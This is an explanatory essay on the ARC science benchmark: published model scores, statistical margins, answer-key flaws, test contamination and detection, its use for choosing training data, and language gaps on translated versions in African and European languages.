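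In 2019, AI2's Aristo project combined eight solvers, including the two used to define the Challenge Set. The strongest was AristoRoBERTa, which AI2 trained further on school reading tests and then on science questions. It scored each answer option using the question, the option and some retrieved sentences. Clark and colleagues report that Aristo got 91.6% on New York's eighth-grade science exam. ARC was harder. AristoRoBERTa got 903 of 1,151 development questions right, or 78.5%, on a mix of both ARC sets and twelfth-grade exams.

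GPT-3 had no such training on science questions. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI reported that it scored 51.4% on the Challenge set without solved examples, 53.2% with one and 51.5% with several. UnifiedQA, which was trained on such questions, scored 27 points higher.

Published scores for general language models then seemed to stall. In 2023, Meta reported only 56.0% for Llama 65B when each answer option was scored separately, but Borchmann measured 70.2% when the prompt included all the options. The jump to GPT-4's 96.3% therefore reflects a change of method as well as a better model. OpenAI published that score in March 2023, using a prompt with 25 solved examples, according to Dataku's *gpt4 benchmark scores fine print*.

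A low score from a recent model may mean that something went wrong in the test. Qwen3-30B scored 94.9% in Wang and colleagues' study, but *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* reports 38.4% for a model of the same name. In that second evaluation, Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 24.6% and 27.4% depending on the prompt, which is about chance level. A model trained for reasoning almost certainly knows some school science, so the software probably picked up letters that weren't the model's final answers. If it had found no answers at all, the score would have been close to zero. Sassella and colleagues apply both a strict and a more flexible rule for extracting answers, because models that reason in writing produce long responses.

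### What a one-point lead means

A score of 96% on the 1,172 Challenge test questions has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, or 13 questions. The margin for the difference between two models scoring at that level is about 1.6 points if we treat their scores as independent.

Comparing the models question by question can narrow this margin, but often not by enough. Suppose one model misses 47 questions (a score of 96.0%), another misses 35 (97.0%), and 20 of the misses are shared. Then the first model alone missed 27 questions, and the second alone missed 15. If the models were equally good, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 13 questions (1.96 × √42), so a lead of 12 could be due to chance. If they shared 30 errors, the limit would be about 9, and the lead would exceed it. Published scores don't show how many errors two models share, so readers can't draw conclusions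 from small differences between leading models.

There is also little left to gain. GPT-4 missed about 43 questions, so even a perfect model could beat it by only 3.7 points.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, which compares ways of training a model further on a particular task. Training a Qwen3 model on ARC raised its Challenge score from 91.2% to 91.8%, or about seven more questions correct. The same procedure raised scores from 51.1% to 76.0% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and from 38.7% to 84.2% on logic circuits. They conclude that ARC has "essentially no headroom" for such comparisons.

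### Wrong and ambiguous answers

Some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. There appears to be no published audit of ARC's answer key, so nobody knows how many answers are wrong or disputable. An audit of MMLU found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 of the 57 subjects, according to *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025).

The closest thing for ARC is an analysis of Aristo's mistakes. Clark and colleagues read 30 of the 248 development questions that AristoRoBERTa got wrong. They found one arguably ambiguous question, about which object will most likely float in water. The answer key lists a table tennis ball, but the model chose a hard rubber ball, which may also float. Clark and colleagues think the words "most likely" resolve the ambiguity, but AristoRoBERTa scored each option separately, so it couldn't compare the two balls.

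Another of the 30 questions has a false premise, which they don't mention. It says that eagles and pelicans "belong to the same family" and asks for one difference between them. Both are birds, but from different families. The expected answer, that they catch food differently, is still the best option.

One ambiguous question in 30 would correspond to about 8 of the 1,151 development questions, but because this estimate rests on a single case, the true number could be as high as about 40. The sample also contains only questions that the model missed, and some may come from the twelfth-grade exams rather than ARC.

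GPT-4 matched the answer key on 96.3% of the questions, so the highest achievable score must be between 96.3% and 100%. If 2% of the key's answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 98%. A model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, for example because it had seen the key in training.

### Test questions in the training data

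ARC's questions and answers are public, and many come from exams that were already available before AI2 collected them. Developers who train a model on large amounts of web text may therefore include some of the test by accident. If a model can work out a share p of the answers and has memorised a share m, and the two are unrelated, its score will be

score = p + m(1 − p)

A model that can work out 60% of the answers and has memorised a random 20% would score 68%. For a model that can work out 95%, the same amount of memorisation adds only one point, but many of the gaps between leading models are no larger than that.

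When OpenAI tested GPT-3, it marked a Challenge question as possibly leaked if any run of 12 words from it appeared in the training data. For the Easy Set, it used runs of 11 words.

| | Questions checked | Possibly leaked | Score on those (%) | Score on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Set | 1,144 | 31 | 45.2 | 51.8 |
| Easy Set | 2,268 | 89 | 77.5 | 69.8 |

GPT-3 did worse on the possibly leaked Challenge questions and better on the possibly leaked Easy ones. Both differences are within the margin of error, about 17 points for the 31 Challenge questions and 9 points for the 89 Easy ones. Leaving these questions out changes the overall scores by 0.3 points or less, so leaks of this kind hardly affected GPT-3's result. But the check can't detect reworded or translated questions, and later models were trained on much more text.

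In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B, on the Challenge test questions and answers until each model had largely memorised them. In other runs, they instead used a translation of the test into one of seven languages, produced by Llama 3 8B. They then tested every model on the original English questions. They repeated the experiment with MMLU.

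| Test copy used in training | Llama 3 8B, ARC Challenge (%) | Qwen1.5 7B, ARC Challenge (%) | Llama 3 8B, MMLU (%) | Qwen1.5 7B, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.2 | 63.8 | 60.1 |
| English | 91.6 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Italian | 79.9 | 61.8 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| French | 74.9 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| Spanish | 73.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 77.5 |
| Japanese | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 62.3 |
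| German | 61.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 73.2 |
| Chinese | 56.2 | 84.0 | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Korean | 46.2 | 52.6 | 68.1 | 62.0 |

Training on the English test raised the Challenge scores by more than 30 points. Training on translated copies had erratic effects. The Italian copy raised Llama's score by 19 points and the Chinese copy raised Qwen's by 20, but the score rose by at least 5 points in only six of the 14 cases, and both models got much worse after training on the Korean copy. On MMLU, every translated copy raised the score.

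Yao and colleagues suspect that the ARC translations were poor. They also suggest that models memorise facts more easily than reasoning, but this doesn't fit well with the English results, in which both models memorised most of the ARC answers. Alternatively, intensive training on a bad translation may have damaged the models. These experiments show the effect of a deliberate leak. An accidental one, with a few copies of the test among trillions of words, would probably have a much smaller effect. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) varies the amount of leaked material by mixing different shares of an Arabic test copy into English training data, though it uses MMLU and a reading test instead of ARC.

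### Can anyone detect a leak?

Yao and colleagues tried three existing detection methods on their models. One checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the test in its published order than in a shuffled order. Another hides an answer option and asks the model to fill it in. On ARC, neither of these two methods detected even the models trained on the English test.

The third method measures how much of the original list of options a model reproduces when given the question. Llama's result rose from 4.9% to 70.7% after training on the English test but stayed at 5.3% or below after training on translations. Qwen reproduced 22.3% before the experiment, so its original training data may have included some ARC questions.

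As an alternative, Yao and colleagues replaced the wrong options with right answers to other questions. The options in the barometer question might become pressure, lustre, competition for food and a plastic spoon. This makes the question much easier for a model that understands it. A model that has only memorised which answers are right will recognise all four and may pick the wrong one. They report that this test also exposed leaks through translation.

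Developers rarely publish such checks. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Twenty included no analysis of leaked test data, and the analyses in the other three didn't cover leaks across languages.

They also tested seven recent models on nine multilingual benchmarks, comparing each model's results on the original questions and on paraphrases. A model that does clearly better on the originals has probably seen them. This happened in 67.9% of model-language combinations on PAWS-X, a 2019 test, but in only 1.7% on the much newer Global MMLU. They didn't test ARC, but it is older than PAWS-X and at least as well known, so the risk that models have seen it is probably high. They warn that such methods may work less well in lower-resource languages, where the paraphrases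 are worse, so a low figure there doesn't prove that a test hasn't leaked.

Other evidence suggests that models don't simply recite ARC. When Balepur and colleagues had models guess the question from the answer options alone, no guess exactly matched the original, although the researchers can't rule out a leak. In a more direct check in 2019, Clark and colleagues tested Aristo on the New York exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not in its datasets. It averaged 92.8% on the fourth-grade exams and 93.3% on the eighth-grade ones, about the same as on the older exams. Aristo, a much weaker system than GPT-4, could thus answer most questions on exams outside its dataset. Leaks are therefore unlikely to be the main reason current models do well on ARC, though they could still account for one model's lead of a point or two over another.

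### Small models and training data

ARC still works well for models that score far below the maximum. *MIRA* (2026) uses both full test sets to compare recurrent language models, which process text in sequence while updating an internal memory. It scores each answer option separately, with length normalisation.

A solved test can also help compare two ways of running the same model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) includes 145 Challenge questions in its comparison of models' scores through a programming interface and a chatbot. With so few questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of almost 5 points, so this sample could reveal only fairly large differences on ARC.

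ARC's most developed use is choosing training data. Training a large model is expensive, so developers train small models on different collections of text and assume that the best collection for a small model will also be the best for a large one. Heineman and colleagues tested this assumption on 30 benchmarks, using models trained on 25 collections. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better model with 1 billion parameters. A benchmark's decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which this was true. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

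They explain differences between benchmarks by two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few scores in training / average score

The signal is how far apart the models' scores are. The noise is how much one model's score moves between checkpoints, the copies developers save during training. Across benchmarks, a higher ratio of signal to noise went with higher decision accuracy (a correlation of 0.79). On the Challenge Set, the models are well spread out, but the scores are noisy. Accuracy for models with 1 billion parameters varied within a range of 1.7 points, or 20 questions, over the last 30 checkpoints.

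Heineman and colleagues found that they could reduce this problem by replacing accuracy with bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(a | q) / number of bytes in a

Here a is the right answer and q is the question. A lower value is better because it means the model assigns the right answer a higher probability. In the moonlight example, the model gave "reflected sunshine" a log-probability of −7.5, which is 10.8 bits. The phrase has 18 bytes, one per character, so the result is 0.60 bits per byte. If more training raised the log-probability to −6.0, bits per byte would fall to 0.48. Under raw-sum scoring, the model would still choose "Earth", at −4.0, so its accuracy would not change. Bits per byte therefore show progress before it is large enough to change the model's answer.

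The table shows the effect of this change for both ARC sets. Decision accuracy is for small models with 150 million parameters. The prediction error comes from a separate experiment that used a series of smaller models to predict the result of a model with 13 billion parameters.

| | Challenge, accuracy | Challenge, bits per byte | Easy, accuracy | Easy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 6.6 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 64.6 |
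| Decision accuracy (%) | 83.3 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Prediction error (%) | 9.7 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 0.8 |

On the Challenge Set, the small models put 250 of the 300 pairs in the right order when measured by accuracy, and 285 when measured by bits per byte. Even models with 60 million parameters reached 94.5% using bits per byte, the best result among the knowledge tests listed. The prediction error is relative, so an error of 9.7% would be about 6 points for a model that scores 60%. These errors come from predictions for a single large model, and some of the differences may be luck.

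The Easy Set is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to use accuracy with very small models, since accuracy on it predicts rankings almost as well as bits per byte do on the Challenge Set. But the 95% for bits per byte doesn't show how well they predict the large models' accuracy, because Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models. Bits per byte also ignore the distractors, so a model could get better at predicting the wording of right answers without getting better at telling them from wrong ones. And the rankings stop at 1 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the best training data for a model of that size is also the best for one many times larger.

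Translation gives ARC another use, because a model near the ceiling in English may still have room to improve in other languages.

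## How far do models fall behind in other languages, and what predicts the gap?

Recent language models still do better in English than in most other languages. The gap tends to be largest in lower-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) compares several models in English and in African languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had the smallest losses, but its accuracy still fell by 10.5 points on AfriMMLU, a translated set of exam questions, and by 13.4 points on AfriXNLI, a translated test of whether one sentence follows from another. On questions about African culture, it fell by only 2.4 points.

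The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers models released around the same time, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than it did on average in the African languages. But on the easiest kind of task, identifying the topic of a text, Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English.

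Neither study used ARC, and there appear to be no published scores for 2026 models on a translated version of it. The most detailed ARC results, from 2024, show where the gaps were largest and give some clues about the causes, but they are too old to show how good the best models are now.

### The translated versions of ARC

The translation with the widest coverage is part of Okapi, which Viet Dac Lai and colleagues released in 2023. They had ChatGPT translate the Challenge Set and three other tests into 31 languages. Scores labelled "multilingual ARC" or "m-ARC" often come from this translation.

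EU20-ARC covers 20 European languages, including some that Okapi lacks, such as Polish, Greek and Estonian. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues created it with DeepL, an online translation service (*Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, 2024). They tagged the parts of each item to preserve its structure during translation, then tested 40 models on the translated benchmark.

*Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) presents Uhura-ARC-Easy, which contains Easy Set questions translated by hired professionals into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. AI4Bharat, an Indian research group, translated ARC into Hindi by machine, and the Korean company Upstage uses a Korean version, Ko-ARC, on its Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard.

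The language gap is a model's score in English minus its score on the same questions in another language. On any of these tests, translation mistakes may cause some of the gap.

### Six African languages

Bayes and colleagues found their translators through Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages. OpenAI supported the project and employs three of the authors.

Because some questions required specialist knowledge, each translator received about 1,000 Easy Set questions but had to translate only 260, and could skip any that were too difficult. Translators could also flag a question and explain the problem in a comment. One flagged question asks which resource Nevada has led the United States in producing since 1961 (the answer is gold). Translators could not use Google Translate, ChatGPT or similar tools, and a coordinator for each language reviewed the translations.

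Skipping questions probably removed some of the most technical ones, so the translated sets may be slightly easier than the original. It also means the languages don't share exactly the same questions. For example, the test has 509 questions in Northern Sotho, 452 in Hausa and 300 in Zulu. For scores near chance level, the margin of error in Hausa is about 4 percentage points.

The models saw all the lettered options together, without solved examples. Each score in the table is an average over five wordings of the prompt.

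| Model | English (%) | Amharic (%) | Hausa (%) | N. Sotho (%) | Swahili (%) | Yoruba (%) | Zulu (%) | African average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8 | 25.5 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 35.2 | 25.0 | 26.8 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7 | 39.6 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 64.6 | 31.0 | 38.0 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.0 | 39.5 | 42.3 | 36.2 | 67.0 | 27.8 | 44.6 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4 | 94.9 | 44.8 | 24.6 | 37.5 | 83.1 | 27.9 | 79.2 | 49.5 |
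| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.9 | 82.7 | 57.4 | 74.9 | 82.0 | 62.4 | 83.4 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 67.3 | 87.3 | 66.5 | 92.7 | 77.0 |
| o1-preview | 99.5 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 96.4 | 89.4 | 94.7 | 92.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B answered most of the questions correctly in English but did no better than chance in five of the six African languages. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the same English score, but their averages across the six languages ranged from 49.5% to 77.0%. A model's English score is therefore a poor predictor of its score in these languages.

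The gap also shrank quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 of June 2023 scored at chance level in Hausa. Its GPT-4o of August 2024 scored 75.5%, and o1-preview, released a month later, scored 90.8%. The size of the improvement in Zulu is less certain because the paper's appendix gives GPT-4's Zulu score as 61.2% instead of 79.2%.

Some of the gap for the open models comes from the prompt. With five solved examples, Gemma 2 27B's score rose by 21 points in Swahili but only 3.4 in English, so its Swahili gap shrank from 28 points to 10.4. Since five examples can't teach a model Swahili or science, Gemma must already have been able to answer many of these questions but failed to do so in the format the prompt required. In Yoruba, where it started close to chance, the examples added only 5.6 points. GPT-4o, which had less trouble with the format, gained between 1 and 7 points in the six languages.

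The wording of the prompt can also affect scores. Across the five wordings, the scores of o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had a standard deviation of 16.5 points in Northern Sotho, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores hardly varied in Amharic or Swahili.

### What a gap of seven points means

On average, o1-preview scored 7.1 points lower in the African languages than in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6 points lower. But o1-preview still got 7.6% of the questions wrong in the African languages, compared with 0.5% in English, which is about 15 times as many mistakes.

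Ratios like this are unstable when one of the numbers is tiny. On a test of 500 questions, an error rate of 0.5% means two or three wrong answers. If o1-preview's true error rate in English were 1%, the ratio would be about 8 instead of 15.

For weak models the problem is at the other end of the scale, where lucky guesses make up much of the score. The correction applied to GPT-5's choices-only score works here too. It estimates the share of questions that a model can answer without guessing:

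corrected score = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

After correcting for random guessing, Llama 3.1 8B scores (0.848 − 0.25)/0.75, or 79.7%, in English and (0.272 − 0.25)/0.75, or 2.9%, on average in the African languages. The correction reduces its African average from about a third of its English score (27.2/84.8) to less than 4%.

| Model | Gap (points) | Errors in English (%) | Errors in African languages (%) | Corrected, English (%) | Corrected, African languages (%) | Share kept (%) |
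|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 15.2 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4 | 7.3 | 59.7 | 90.3 | 20.4 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9 | 5.1 | 23.0 | 93.2 | 69.3 | 74 |
| o1-preview | 7.1 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 99.3 | 89.9 | 90 |

Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have similar gaps in points, but the larger model keeps almost six times as large a share of its English performance. The smaller model's gap can't get much wider because its scores in African languages are already at the bottom of the scale. As before, if a model can rule out some of the options, its score will overstate how many questions it can answer without guessing.

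### Twenty European languages

The European results cover languages with much more training text. The table shows Thellmann and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.1 70B next to each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models.

| Language | Family | Share of web text (%) | ARC score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | 45.05 | 80 |
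| German | Germanic | 5.47 | 73 |
| Spanish | Romance | 4.50 | 76 |
| French | Romance | 4.22 | 75 |
| Italian | Romance | 2.64 | 76 |
| Portuguese | Romance | 2.02 | 73 |
| Dutch | Germanic | 1.83 | 73 |
| Polish | Slavic | 1.68 | 72 |
| Czech | Slavic | 1.09 | 72 |
| Swedish | Germanic | 0.63 | 74 |
| Hungarian | Uralic | 0.56 | 70 |
| Greek | Hellenic | 0.55 | 69 |
| Romanian | Romance | 0.52 | 73 |
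| Danish | Germanic | 0.45 | 72 |
| Slovak | Slavic | 0.37 | 68 |
| Finnish | Uralic | 0.35 | 67 |
| Bulgarian | Slavic | 0.29 | 67 |
| Lithuanian | Baltic | 0.16 | 64 |
| Slovenian | Slavic | 0.15 | 68 |
| Estonian | Uralic | 0.14 | 64 |
| Latvian | Baltic | 0.12 | 64 |

The paper lists ARC scores of 75%, 76% and 72% for Slovak, Bulgarian and Lithuanian, but the ARC and MMLU columns seem to be swapped in those three rows. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 69.9% for the Slavic languages. Swapping the columns back, as in the table above, gives an average of 69.4%, which is closer to that figure than the 72.6% average of the printed scores.

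Languages with more web text generally score higher. Among the 20 languages other than English, the rank correlation between score and amount of web text is about 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, scores are far from proportional to the amount of text. German has about 45 times as much web text as Latvian but scores only 9 points higher.

Language family may explain some of the exceptions. Swedish, Hungarian, Greek and Romanian each make up between 0.5% and 0.65% of web text. Swedish and Romanian, which belong to the same families as English and French, score 74% and 73%, while Hungarian and Greek score 70% and 69%. Thellmann and colleagues suggest that Swedish and Danish benefit from training text in English and other Germanic languages. This is plausible, but Germanic languages have no great advantage overall. Excluding English, they average 73%, slightly below the Romance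 languages' 74.5%. Differences of a point or two between individual languages could also be due to chance.

The gap also depends on the model. Thellmann and colleagues compared ARC scores in nine languages, including English, that each make up at least 1% of web text with scores in the 12 that each make up less. Gemma 2 27B scored 4.2 points higher in the first group, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 5.5 points higher. The difference was 26 points for Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model that did very well on the English versions of other tests. The researchers infer that its training concentrated on a few languages.

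### How the scoring method affects the gap

Thellmann and colleagues almost certainly scored each option separately, though they don't state whether their models saw the options together. They report Mistral 7B's score on the French Challenge Set both without length normalisation (40.3%) and with it (46.6%), and length normalisation only makes sense when the software scores the full text of each option.

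Their ARC scores also seem to combine the Challenge and Easy Sets. Mistral 7B averages 61.4% across the five Romance languages, with little variation among them, but scores 46.6% on the French Challenge Set. Combining the sets would also explain how Llama 3.1 70B could reach 80% in English with separate scoring, even though Borchmann measured 64% on the Challenge Set alone.

*MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on the Okapi translations of the Challenge Set alone, again scoring each option separately. Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.1% in English and averaged 50.5% in the other languages, a gap of 19.6 points. Gemma 2 9B had a similar gap, scoring 67.8% in English and averaging 47.8% in the other languages.

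Scoring each answer option separately can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. It lowers a strong model's English score, which leaves less room for a drop in other languages. But it also makes the result depend on the exact wording of the right option, so a correct but unnatural translation lowers the score of a model that might have picked the right letter.

With joint presentation, models may handle the answer letters worse in other languages than in English. In Li and colleagues' experiments with MMLU, some models favored particular answer letters much more strongly in Chinese or Arabic than in English. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.0% in Yoruba, but it may have failed to use the answer letters, as some small base models did in English, so the score doesn't prove that it knew no Yoruba.

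The 16-point gap between English and Latvian can't be compared directly with the gaps in Uhura, because the studies differ in scoring method, question set and translator, as well as in language.

### Too little training text

The most obvious explanation for the gap is that models are trained on much less text in other languages. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports that only 8% of Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1.2 trillion, were in languages other than English. Bayes and colleagues report that each African language makes up 0.01% or less of the commonly used training collections. Even Latvian, at the bottom of the European table, has at least 12 times that share.

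A correlation between web text and scores doesn't show that more text would close the gap. Languages with a lot of web text also tend to have better translation software and more of the world's written knowledge. Experiments that change a model's training are better evidence.

One such experiment is AfroLlama, which *Lugha-Llama* describes as a version of Llama 3 8B with further training on English and five African languages. Uhura includes four of these languages. AfroLlama scored 31.4% in Hausa and 32.1% in Yoruba, compared with 23.2% and 24.3% for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. In Swahili it was only 2 points better. It did not improve in Northern Sotho or Amharic, which were not part of its further training. This is roughly what we would expect if the amount of training text in a language matters, but the gains are modest, and AfroLlama scored much lower in English, at 57.3% compared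 with 81.9%. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) applies similar further training to newer open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

The quality of the text matters too. In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that selects and cleans training data, trained a series of small models on equal amounts of English and one other language. It did this for 13 languages, with three versions of the training text for each:

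- random samples of web text in both languages
- cleaned English text and a random sample in the other language
- cleaned text in both languages

Each model was trained on 60 billion tokens of text, so differences in the scores should reflect the quality of the text. DatologyAI averaged each model's results on translated versions of MMLU and the ARC Challenge Set and on Belebele, a reading test. Cleaning only the English half improved results in 12 of the 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. Cleaning both halves with methods adapted to each language improved them by 16.9%. These are relative gains, so a model scoring 40% would rise to about 41.6% in the first case and 46.8% in the second.

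In the first result, the models improved in languages whose training text had not changed, so something they learned from better English text must have carried over. The size of the second gain suggests that this transfer can't replace good text in the language itself.

DatologyAI also trained larger models on one trillion tokens, of which about 80 billion were in the 13 other languages. That is about 6 billion tokens per language, or 0.6% of the total, similar to Swedish's share of Common Crawl. The company reports that these models matched open models that used 4 to 10 times as much computation. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in showing that cleaning data works, and none of its languages is as short of text as Yoruba or Hausa. Still, the results suggest that a small share of training text can be enough if the text is good.

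When a language has too little text to select from, developers can translate text into it. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated a large collection of educational English web pages into nine languages and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the result. On a group of tests that included ARC, the model averaged 44.4% in Swahili, compared with 40.2% for a Gemma model twice its size. In Welsh, the scores were 38.7% and 32.3%. The choice of pages seems to matter. In DatologyAI's experiments, translations of randomly chosen English documents hardly helped, while translations of high-quality ones raised scores by 5.1%.

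### Words split into many tokens

Another explanation is the way models split text into tokens. A model's vocabulary of tokens usually reflects the text its developers had, which is mostly English. The model may read a common English word as a single token but split a Yoruba or Amharic word into several fragments, each with little meaning of its own. Bayes and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for low scores in Amharic, which has its own script.

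The results don't support the idea that a language's script is a major cause of the gap in the stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.7% in Amharic, far higher than in Hausa (57.4%) or Yoruba (62.4%), which both use the Latin alphabet. GPT-4o also did better in Amharic than in Yoruba.

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, looked at the question more systematically. They calculated how many tokens each of 17 languages needs to express the same content as English, and compared this with how much worse five recent models understood texts in that language. They found no conclusive link, either with the number of tokens or with the use of a non-Latin script. The amount of digital text and other resources in a language was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between a language's resource level and its gap.

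This doesn't rule out an effect of splitting. The researchers counted tokens with a single OpenAI vocabulary, although the five models came from five different developers. A sample of so few languages can also reveal only a fairly strong relationship. Splitting makes a model slower and more expensive to use in the affected languages, whether or not it lowers the score.

### Weak links between languages inside the model

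DatologyAI's results show that knowledge can carry over from English to other languages. This requires a model to treat a question in Swahili as similar to the same question in English. We can check this in an open model, because each layer represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. If the model treats two sentences as having the same meaning, their embeddings should be close together.

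Kargaran and colleagues turned this idea into a score between 0 and 1. They took 100 English sentences and their translations and measured the similarity of every English sentence to every translated one. Write c(i, j) for the similarity of sentence i in one language to sentence j in the other. A pair counts as matched if

c(i, i) > c(i, j) and c(i, i) > c(j, i) for every other sentence j

A pair matches if each sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other sentence in that language. The score for a layer is the share of the 100 pairs that match, and the researchers averaged it over the layers. If 70 Swahili sentences match their English versions at a layer, its score is 0.70. With random numbers in place of embeddings, each pair would have only a 1 in 199 chance of matching, so a high score can't be luck.

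In some languages, a model gives even unrelated sentences very similar embeddings, so raw similarity would make the link with English look stronger than it is. Using relative similarity avoids this problem.

Kargaran and colleagues then compared these scores with the models' accuracy in each language on translated ARC, translated MMLU and Belebele, and found an average correlation of 0.90. A model therefore tends to do better in languages that it represents similarly to English. This fits earlier work by other researchers, who found that Llama 2's middle layers gave higher probabilities to English words than to words in the language it was about to write in.

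The strong correlation makes the method useful for estimating how a model will do in languages that have no ARC translation, since it needs only 100 translated sentences. But the correlation doesn't prove that weak links cause low scores. Languages with little training text have both, and the lack of text could cause each separately. It could also lower scores by weakening the links. With too little Yoruba to learn from, a model may never connect Yoruba words to what it has learned in English.

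### Misreading or missing knowledge?

A model may fail on a translated question because it doesn't understand the question or because it can't recall the science. ARC scores alone can't distinguish these causes, but da Silva and Eicher designed their experiment to measure only understanding. Their models read an article and answered questions about it, and the article contained all the information they needed. The questions and answers were always in English, and only the language of the article changed.

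The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators publish in many languages that other multilingual tests leave out. The main experiment used 150 articles in 18 languages. The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure of word overlap that AI2 also used for ARC-DA.

The models scored 0.456 on average when they read the English article and 0.078 lower (about 17%) when they read one of 16 translations. All five did worse with the translations, so misreading remains a problem in models from 2026. The smallest losses were 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.063 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

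The size of the gap is harder to judge because F1 probably exaggerates it. A model that reads an article in English can copy the words of the expected answer, but one that reads it in Portuguese has to choose its own English words, so some correct answers get lower F1 scores. This could explain why even Portuguese, which has plenty of training text, had a gap of 0.061, and why the gap was larger on questions about details stated in the text than on questions that required more interpretation.

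The additional loss compared with Portuguese, which may be a better guide to misreading, averaged only 0.016. It was largest in Ayacucho Quechua (0.059), Aymara (0.048) and Fon (0.043). The models did better in Swahili than in Portuguese. People who compared pairs of answers without knowing the language of the article preferred the one from the higher-resource language in 61.6% of the 138 cases where they had a preference. This suggests that the loss is real but modest.

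An ARC question may be easier to misread than an article. It is often a single sentence, so a model that hasn't learned the Yoruba word for "decay" has little context to infer its meaning from. In an article, the same idea is likely to come up several times.

A lack of scientific knowledge can't explain much of the gap on ARC. GPT-4o answered 94.9% of the Easy Set questions correctly in English, so it had learned almost all the science it needed for them. When it missed a question in Yoruba that it had answered correctly in English, and the translation was sound, it either misread the question or failed to connect it with what it had learned in English.

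An evaluator could separate these two failures by having the model translate each missed question into English and then answer its own translation. If the translation is accurate and the new answer is right, the model could read the question but couldn't use its knowledge in the original language. If the translation is wrong, the model failed at reading the question.

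## How much of the gap comes from the translation?

A model can read a language well, know the science and still miss a translated question because the translation is wrong. A reported language gap therefore has two parts:

reported gap = (English score − score on a faultless translation) + (score on a faultless translation − score on the actual translation)

Part of the gap comes from the model and part from faults in the translated test. Nobody has a faultless translation, so researchers estimate the effect of these faults by comparing a machine translation with a careful human one, or by repairing a translation and rerunning the models. Faults can also narrow the gap, because some make a question easier.

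### How a translation can damage a question

The examples in this table are invented.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lost technical term | "Lustre", the right answer to a question about minerals, becomes "splendour" | Lowers it |
| Options that become synonyms | "Mass" and "weight" become the same everyday word | Lowers it if one of them is right, raises it if both are wrong |
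| Grammar that reveals the answer | "The animal that lays eggs is a" has the options hen, dog, cat and horse. In Spanish, the feminine "una" fits only "gallina" (hen) | Raises it |
| Question that no longer fits its options | "Plants get their energy from" comes before "sunlight". Finnish expresses "from" with an ending on the noun, and the translated option lacks it | Lowers it, mainly with separate scoring |
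| Lost negation | "Which of these is not a metal?" loses its "not" | Lowers it, often below chance |

Two synonymous options make a question harder if one of them is the intended answer, and easier if neither is. A model that knows an astronaut's weight changes on a trip to the Moon still has to guess if two options both mean "weight". If the question asks what a thermometer measures, the model can rule out both, because only one option can be right.

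Clumsy wording also has more effect when each answer option is scored separately. It then lowers accuracy if it is in the right option and raises it if it is in a wrong one.

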